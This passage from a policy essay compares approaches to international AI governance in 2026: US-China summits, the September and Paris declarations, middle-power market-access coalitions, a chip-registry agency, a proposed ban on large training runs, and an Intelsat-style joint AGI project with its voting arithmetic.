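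China also objects to outside control, but directs its objection at the United States. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the November chip rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the use of one country's law on another's territory. The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persists but asked to settle the matter by consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party, so they are good sources for Beijing's public position.

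China is friendlier than the United States to international institutions, at least officially. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported discussing an international AI body within the United Nations. It also called on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. Such a UN body could leave China in control of its own developers, whereas a Western club that withheld chips would be the kind of group China opposes.

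Neither government follows its principle consistently. The United States rejects foreign rules for American companies but imposes its own rules on data centres worldwide. China condemns export controls but has its own on rare earths and other critical minerals. It suspended some of these controls until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

### Leicht's argument against agreeing in advance

Someone could dislike national control and still think it is the only realistic option. Leicht comes close to that position in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He accepts that purely national policy is unlikely to deal with races between countries or the misuse of open models, but he argues that governments will almost never agree on binding measures before transformative AI arrives, however well designed they are.

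His first reason is that the leading powers have little incentive to join a coalition. The United States has most of the frontier developers and much of the power over chips, so it can change how companies build AI through its own institutions. It may want factories, bases or cooperation on export controls from its allies, but it can regulate AI without their help. China could propose its own scheme, but countries that joined would risk losing American chips and models. Both powers would also have to let outsiders check confidential models and training runs, which neither wants to do. Middle powers have little leverage, and the two leading powers may see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

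The second reason is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's main example is the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to American chips. He thinks governments that understood the stakes would have contested their tiers, and he saw little sign of this. Allied protests were part of the background when Washington dropped the rule in May 2025, which makes the example less convincing now. The call by middle-power leaders in September 2026 also suggests that more governments are now paying attention.

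The most original part of the argument is that governments will keep changing their minds about AI as it advances, and each change can reopen a settled bargain. Officials might be negotiating about deepfakes and copyright when their heads of government start to worry about cyberattacks and military power. Leicht says this almost killed the EU AI Act, which began as technical product legislation and became a matter for national leaders once AI was politically important. If, to take an invented figure, there were a 50% chance each year of a change large enough to reopen the talks, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would have about a one in eight chance of being finished without interruption.

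Leicht therefore expects agreements to come after some shock has aligned the governments' interests. His historical model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States signed when one could no longer afford the naval race and the other had little need to continue it. He suggests four possible triggers:

- an AI-assisted cyberattack or pathogen that threatens states
- the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors
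- an arms race that becomes too expensive for the leaders
- economic disruption that causes mass migration

The talks would be rushed and narrow, with leaders making the decisions themselves. His favourite precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which covered one danger from one country and won the support of China and Russia. He concedes that it did not last, because the United States withdrew three years later. This is a common weakness of deals that one government can leave at will.

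Rushed talks can also produce terrible agreements, and Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. He wants researchers to prepare short proposals now, each of which leaders could adopt on its own in a crisis. After a serious cyberattack, for instance, governments might accept a duty to report incidents within 48 hours even if they rejected inspections. He also wants more AI expertise in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar.

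The number of unused proposals gives Leicht's pessimism some support. Natorski cites a survey that had mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023. But preparing to respond to a disaster is a poor substitute for preventing it when the first one could be very large, such as an AI-designed pandemic. Leicht admits that his approach is second best. If he is right about feasibility and the danger is as great as some developers say, the outlook is grim, and his argument doesn't show that national control works well.

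His own examples also allow for earlier action than he suggests. Leaders signed the naval treaty because the cost of a race had become obvious to them, not because the race had caused a war. In AI, the costs could become obvious to leaders before a catastrophe.

### Three summits in 2026

The meetings between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2026 are the best test of Leicht's argument so far. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to set up boards for trade and investment but announced no major breakthrough on technology. They also discussed AI safety, partly because of Anthropic's limited release of an early Mythos model in the preceding weeks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that China was sceptical of Mythos at first, then began to worry that American companies might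 develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remained exposed. This is more hopeful than Leicht's account because a new capability changed a government's incentives before any disaster, though the trigger was still an event rather than a well-designed proposal.

When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs but quotes analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

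On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. The chip rule came six days after his statement.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November despite the quarrel over chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*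 (2026) describes a joint declaration on strategic stability, security and energy that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed the same day, and does not mention AI among its subjects.

| Commitment | How firmly agreed | Known to be operating by early December | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Announced in September | Partly; Bessent planned to advance it in Shenzhen | Yes, by attending |
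| Channel for serious incidents | Announced by both governments in September | No confirmation | Only the messages it receives, not the incidents that go unreported |
| Exchange on testing before release | An American expectation in November | No confirmation | The methods perhaps, but not whether developers use them |
| Humans in major military decisions | Oral, by Bessent's account | Unknown | No agreed method |

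The military commitment would be the most important of these if it held, but it is the hardest to check. A commander who approves a computer's list of 500 targets in a minute is "involved" in some sense, and outsiders could not prove even that without records that no army wants to share. A government can use the incident channel only to pass on what it knows, so a hotline would have carried no message about the Medicare breach in the weeks before OpenAI noticed it.

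Trump and Xi could meet again on 14 and 15 December, when the G20 group of large economies holds its summit near Miami. China announced in November that Xi planned to attend, but on 4 December Trump said only that China would be represented in some form. By then, no new AI agreement had followed the Shenzhen meeting.

### What two governments can settle

Nearly all frontier developers work under American or Chinese law, so a bilateral limit on the most dangerous training runs would cover most of the current risk and ease the race between the two countries. Two governments can also reach an agreement faster than a coalition of twenty.

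Such a deal leaves out everyone else, including some countries it needs. DigiChina's contributors disagree about how much this matters for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Feifei Hung, also of the Asia Society, says Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on negotiations it has no part in. Aidan Powers-Riggs, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks neither power can shape that fate without Taiwan's consent, because doing so would endanger the world economy. Both may be right. Taiwan could wreck a deal it had no part in writing, so excluding it is a risk to the deal as well as an injustice.

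Larger meetings don't necessarily solve the problem. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The other members would attend the summit but not necessarily take part in the two leaders' talks.

The best argument for national control is that only a state can send inspectors into a building. For data centres in Malaysia, that state is Malaysia, and the November chip rule shows most clearly why Washington needs other governments. American officials have no right to search a Malaysian data centre. They can refuse to license its next order, and under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. But Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports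 of AI processors and their electricity use, the information an American inspector would want.

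## The case for coalitions that set and check common rules

Malaysia could hand that information to Washington under a bilateral deal, but supporters of coalitions want all member governments to collect the same information about data centres and models, check it the same way, and agree beforehand on what to do if a developer or a government breaks the rules.

One argument for coalitions is that sharing specialists lowers the cost of testing AI models. Suppose twenty governments each want a team of thirty specialists to test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. They would need 600 specialists, who are rare and can usually earn more at AI companies. If the governments shared, two teams of thirty could test every model and check each other's work. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would struggle to staff even one team alone. Developers would also benefit from having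 one standard to meet instead of twenty.

A coalition also gives its members more bargaining power. OpenAI or the US government can ignore a request from Norway more easily than one from a bloc that buys a large share of the world's AI services.

But governments that share a standard also share its mistakes. If all twenty rely on one test that fails to detect a model's ability to design a virus, all twenty will miss it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants countries to exchange more on how they evaluate risks but stressed in November that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Letting members add requirements to a common minimum would avoid the worst of this problem, though developers would lose some of the benefit of a single standard.

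### Existing bodies and their powers

Governments have already set up or proposed several bodies that do some of this work. None of them can directly compel a frontier developer to do anything.

| Body | Who belongs | What it does | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | National AI safety and security institutes or similar offices. The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Develops tests for AI models and runs some of them jointly | No |
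| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere. Early signatories included the EU, the UK and the US | Sets duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | It binds states that ratify it, but has no penalties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Forty experts on the panel, all UN members in the Dialogue | The panel reviews evidence and governments discuss it | No |
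| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, which proposed it in 2025, and states that join | Promotes cooperation on AI development and rules, and access for poorer countries | China proposed no inspections or penalties |

The network of institutes has the most relevant technical experience. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters a lot for a coalition because if two institutes test the same model and disagree, a developer can quote whichever result it prefers.

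The second exercise covered ten languages, from English to Telugu and Kiswahili, and two models from Mistral and Google. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Sharing the work clearly helped with the languages, since few countries have testers fluent in all ten.

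In the first two exercises, the institutes chose models whose weights anyone could download, so they did not need a company's permission. Testing an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic requires the company's permission, unless a national law gives the institutes access.

The Council of Europe convention is the only legally binding instrument in the table, but it deals mainly with other problems. It covers the use of AI by governments and by companies acting for them, and lets each state choose how to deal with other private companies. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention might help a citizen whom a welfare algorithm treats unfairly, but it would do little about a dangerous training run in California, even if the United States ratified it.

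A respected account of the evidence from the UN panel might narrow the disagreement over AI's importance, which Leicht sees as an obstacle to agreements. In September the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged outside experts, including those at frontier developers, to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel still depends on the information developers choose to share with it.

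### The September call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at the UN for stronger control of frontier AI. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on the Finnish president's website.

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

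The first demand is oddly addressed to companies, since only the governments that signed can make testing mandatory. The third demand is the most ambitious, and *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the word "explore" commits nobody to building it. The leaders also did not define the thresholds or create any testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). Even if the institution convened states, they would still have to decide what to do.

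News reports disagree about how many countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission, while Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, counts 20. The published statement has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the Commission, and two are Finnish, because both the president and the prime minister signed. That leaves 20 countries:

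- **European Union members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Other European countries:** Iceland, Moldova and Norway
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before the public did.

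According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. The first signatories included no country with a leading frontier developer and only eight of the EU's 27 governments. They included two important chip-industry suppliers, the Netherlands and Germany, but not Japan or South Korea.

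Donald Trump rejected any such scheme in his speech to the UN General Assembly the next day. Other leaders' absence from the call was a weaker sign of opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his own UN speech to promise British leadership on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). More leaders endorsed the call later, bringing the total to over 30 by the end of October.

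### The Paris Call

France organised its own declaration. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video, including leaders from eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but are not on the Canadian government's published list of signatories, which NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) reproduces.

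The main advance over September was that ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The commitments are also more specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will draw on the network of institutes to build a common framework for evaluating models, and will publish non-sensitive results in one public repository. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to have ways to shut them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

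The signatories also promised earlier warnings of serious incidents. This promise addresses a real failure, since OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But the Paris Call is voluntary, and Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement. Another such delay would embarrass OpenAI but bring no penalty under the Call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

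Policymakers also agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This promise has received less attention than the others, but it could matter most. If they turn it into law, victims could sue in their own countries, and developers would have a financial reason to be careful even without an international inspector.

Governments can enforce the laws they have while they negotiate better ones. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole diplomatic effort is a distraction. He told cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions.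 He is right that governments shouldn't wait for a treaty, but existing law has gaps, as Australia found after the Medicare breach.

### Making market access conditional

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a coalition that would not need American or Chinese consent, in a plan summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined market only to developers that met agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. Members would share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr want members to bring a common agenda and clear red lines to the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

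A developer might submit a new model to one of the bloc's shared facilities a month or two before release. Testers would use common tests to try to make it help with cyberattacks or weapons, and auditors would check whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. Every member's regulator would get the results. If the model passed, the developer could sell it throughout the bloc. If it failed, or the developer refused to take part, each regulator would close its own market to the model under its own law, so the bloc would not need an international police force.

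Small countries gain the most from common rules. Suppose a developer makes €50 million of profit a year in South Africa and €2 billion in Europe, and proper testing would cost it €200 million. The company would leave if South Africa alone demanded the tests, but if South Africa adopted the same tests as Europe, meeting its requirements would cost almost nothing extra.

Competition between developers also helps. If OpenAI withdrew from the bloc rather than accept an audit, Anthropic or Google could take its customers, so each company has a reason to accept the rules even if they would all prefer none. Competition would not have this effect if the developers refused together, or if the US government forbade them to cooperate.

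Carrying out the threat would also hurt the governments that make it. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that in June, after Washington made Anthropic cut off foreign users, Macron pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. A government that has just pleaded for access will find it hard to threaten to refuse the next model. The threat is more believable if governments would only delay a new model for testing while the previous one stays on sale, since few hospitals or businesses would suffer much from waiting two months.

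A test at the point of sale would still miss internal models such as the one behind the Medicare breach. Audits could help if they covered every model a company was running rather than one product. The bloc could require such an audit before a company sells anything there, although American officials might object to foreigners inspecting models with military uses.

### An agency with chips behind it

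Belfield's design applies the checks earlier, at the training run. Each government would first regulate developers on its own territory. A company planning a run above a threshold, which he puts at 10^26 operations, would notify its national regulator. Later it might have to submit a written case that the run would be acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and wait for approval. It would also have to prove that its security was good enough and let independent testers examine the model before release.

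An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's regime was good enough. Belfield would let it grow out of the existing network of institutes, starting with joint evaluations. Governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin monitoring compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. The agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, so that members would gain something as well as take on obligations.

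The Secure Chips Agreement would penalize violations by barring countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Members would give each of these chips a unique identity, enter it in a registry, and track it from owner to owner with random audits. A government that expelled the agency's inspectors, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors, would lose its supply of new chips. If a company started an undeclared training run, its own government could halt the run and impose sanctions.

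An inspector could check some of this without seeing what a company was doing. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to chips picked at random. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that should be idle and its owner is secretly using 5% of them. If the auditor challenges 100, the chance of hitting at least one busy chip is about 99.4% (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 100). Random checks are therefore effective for chips in the registry, even when the auditor challenges only a small share of them. The auditor can't challenge chips in a warehouse it doesn't know about, so the registry has to come first.

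The penalty would be severe for Brazil, which has to import its chips, and milder for China, which makes some of its own. It would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design the best ones. Belfield's agreement builds on existing American export controls, so in practice the United States would have to submit voluntarily to the same agency as everyone else.

The scheme also assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, as Belfield acknowledges. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as training GPT-2, and another increase of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, which nobody could hide. But if better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a regulator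 using the old threshold would miss it.

### A ban on large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, want to stop frontier development rather than supervise it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

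An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join later. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Most countries would join the agreement without a seat on the council, so the United States and China would dominate the coalition.

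The limits depend on the total number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits are very strict. The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted compute to train. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one at anything near today's scale.

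To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to those facilities until chips could reliably report their own use.

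Some arithmetic helps explain the figure of 16. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed for low-precision work, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. That leaves a fairly comfortable margin against a single cheat, but a group that hid a dozen such clusters and managed to train across them could reach the banned level in two months.

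Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would make a training run of 10^24 operations more dangerous each year. Belfield would let his threshold rise so that it continued to cover only the few largest systems. He wants to monitor the most advanced developers, while Scher and colleagues want to stop them from advancing further. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of their proposal to verify, because inspectors can count chips but would need interviews and whistleblowers to learn what researchers were working on.

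A country that broke the agreement would face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chips and chipmaking equipment. If those failed, the members would disrupt its project themselves. The authors acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, could leak secrets to inspectors, and would create some risk of authoritarian control.

They also argue that a deal between only two countries would not be enough. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. If that is right, the United States and China could start a long halt together but would need most other countries to maintain it.

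Whether the plan is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and on that premise their limits are hard to call excessive. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand would think the plan sacrifices decades of medical and economic progress for little gain. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist now, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

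### Pooling computers and research

The three designs need different amounts of help from the superpowers. Middle powers could start the market-access plan themselves, Belfield's agreement needs the countries that control chips, and a halt needs both the United States and China. The plans that are easiest to start would also give the least control over training.

Some Europeans would therefore start by building AI rather than regulating it. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes that the EU form a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 leading models, while all other countries together released 13. Club members would fund joint research into less conventional approaches, such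 as AI for robots, in the hope of a breakthrough that needs less money.

The coalition's members would also share computers. The EU is spending €20 billion on "gigafactories", data centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips. Under the proposal, a Canadian laboratory could use them if Canada paid a reasonable share and let Europeans use Canadian machines in return. They would then offer the results to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

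Before India's AI summit in February 2026, ECFR wrote that the club could eventually extend to regulation, but that most middle powers, including Japan and India, weren't interested yet. The September call suggests that interest has grown since then, though Japan and India were not among the original signatories.

Critics can fairly object that such a club gives its members access to AI but no influence over the frontier. Even five centres with 100,000 chips each would have only half a million in total, while Belfield projects that a single frontier run in 2030 will use tens of millions of H100s. Newer chips count for several H100s each, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The club would probably produce good models that trailed the best ones. Owning a slightly worse model wouldn't let Germany inspect OpenAI, and if the club did catch up, it would add another competitor to the race.

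The best reply is that a country with an adequate model of its own is better placed to refuse untested foreign ones. Suppose that losing American models would cost a country €10 billion a year if it had no substitute, but €2 billion if it could switch to the club's model. A threat to close its market over an untested model would be barely believable without the substitute, but the country might hold out if it had one. Pooling would then strengthen the market-access plan rather than compete with it. Macron made a version of this argument in June, when he called for cooperation among democracies but promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

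Pooled research could also produce better evaluators. People who have trained large models are more likely to know where a developer might hide a problem, and shared computers would let them run expensive tests without asking a company for help.

This reply works for influence over what companies sell, but it is much weaker for influence over what they train. A fallback model gives its owners no right to enter an American data centre, and a developer that cares more about reaching AGI first than about European revenue could keep training.

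Middle powers have so far found it easier to endorse pooling their AI efforts than to do it. In November 2025 Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, and several colleagues published a blueprint for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) presents the blueprint as a way to avoid choosing between dependence and weakness. Canada has since put $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI, but it is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian company.

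## The case for one jointly owned international AGI project

Canada's choice makes sense if the best that middle powers can build together is a model slightly behind the frontier. A joint project would be more attractive if it included the United States, which seems to have little reason to share because it is so far ahead. But in the 1960s, the United States founded Intelsat to share control of communications satellites, which it could have deployed alone. The most detailed proposal for a joint AGI project copies Intelsat.

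### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted two of their ideas, a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States already led in satellite communications. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company owned half by telephone companies and half by the public, to build the satellite system with other countries.

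According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), other governments put no substantial pressure on Washington to share. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology.

The United States shared Intelsat because doing so served its own aims. It wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and a system that Washington imposed on them would have been poor propaganda. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, from building a private network first. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, and it planned to use lower satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. Each Intelsat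 satellite stayed above one point on the equator, so the ground stations could be simpler.

Other countries also had bargaining power, because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end and an international body with one vote per country allocated the radio frequencies.

Unlike a telephone network, which is worth little until other countries connect to it, AGI could transform the American economy and armed forces without a single foreign user. But the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, whereas it made its own satellites and rockets. Forethought thinks this gives allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964. It does while the United States still needs new chips, but that power will shrink once the country has enough to build AGI.

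### The rules of 1964

Negotiators signed an interim agreement in August 1964, only two years after Congress acted. Washington kept the talks small and avoided the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to stall and developing countries to demand equal votes. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. All sides put off the hardest questions by promising to negotiate a permanent agreement later.

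Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Counting long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as new members joined, but the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so it could always pass ordinary decisions and block any proposal.

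Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed at least 4 points from Europe. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, exactly what the three non-European allies held. Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months, but could not stop it if all three allies sided with the United States.

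Members made most decisions unanimously. They may have bargained until everyone was content, or the Europeans may have seen little point in voting against a partner that would usually win.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following years. It also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

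The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Then competition arrived from several directions:

- **Domestic satellites:** Canada launched one in 1972, and an American one followed in 1974.
- **Regional systems:** Europe had its own rocket by 1979, and its regional system, Eutelsat, began operating in 1982.
- **American companies:** President Reagan let them compete with Intelsat from 1984.
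- **Fibre-optic cables:** The first one crossed the Atlantic in 1988, and cables took over most of Intelsat's telephone business in the 1990s.

Intelsat had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices everywhere. After the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

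The monopoly lasted roughly as long as the United States controlled the West's rockets. An AGI project's monopoly would probably depend on advanced chips in the same way, and could end once a country outside the project learned to make them.

### Nine founders and everyone else

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, set out his "Intelsat for AGI" in January 2026. Five of its nine founding countries would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their role in making chips. Taiwan plays a bigger role than any of them, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

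Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 training operations. A member could exceed it only with the project's permission and under checks that the new model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

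Such large runs are meant to put the project so far ahead that it can stop for months when its models become dangerous. They would also bring AGI closer, which MacAskill says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the process. This is a gamble, because the extra time is useful only if the project keeps its lead and its managers are willing to use that time.

The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have stopped training frontier models, whether or not they join. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

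MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing get their 10% for free, the other investors must cover the full cost. The United States would then pay about $578 billion of the first trillion and receive 52% of the profits.

Half of the gift would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, Iceland would receive about $660 per person and India about $6. Because the equal shares heavily favor tiny countries, negotiators from large poor countries would probably object. Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI.

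### Counting the votes

The United States could pass every ordinary decision alone, so no other member's vote would change the result. If France bought 10% of the project, it would have no more power over the budget than a country that bought 2%.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach the two-thirds required for major decisions. The other eight founders have 15 points in total, just enough if they all agree. If a founder with 1% refused, the United States would need support from a country that bought in later. Overall, it would need 31% of the shares held by other members (14.7 of 48 points), the same proportion as in 1964 (12.5 of 39.9 points).

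The plan also requires six of the nine founders to agree, a condition that Intelsat lacked. This requirement gives a small founder more influence than its money does. If the United States votes yes and the other eight founders are each equally likely to vote yes or no, any one of the eight has a 27% chance of deciding whether the requirement is met, which happens when exactly four of the other seven vote yes.

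Companies complicate the calculation because they could buy shares but would get no votes. If their shares are not counted, the American percentage of the votes rises.

| Who buys the last 23% | Points that carry votes | American share of votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
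| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself once companies held 22 of the 23 points. If the shares of countries in good standing also carried no votes, it would reach two-thirds once companies held 12. This reading is plausible because the draft treaty promises non-members part of the profits but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

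The headcount requirement would then be the only check on the United States, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could choose the developer, release a model's weights and amend the treaty without any ally's consent. The omission is probably a mistake, but it would have serious consequences in a real treaty.

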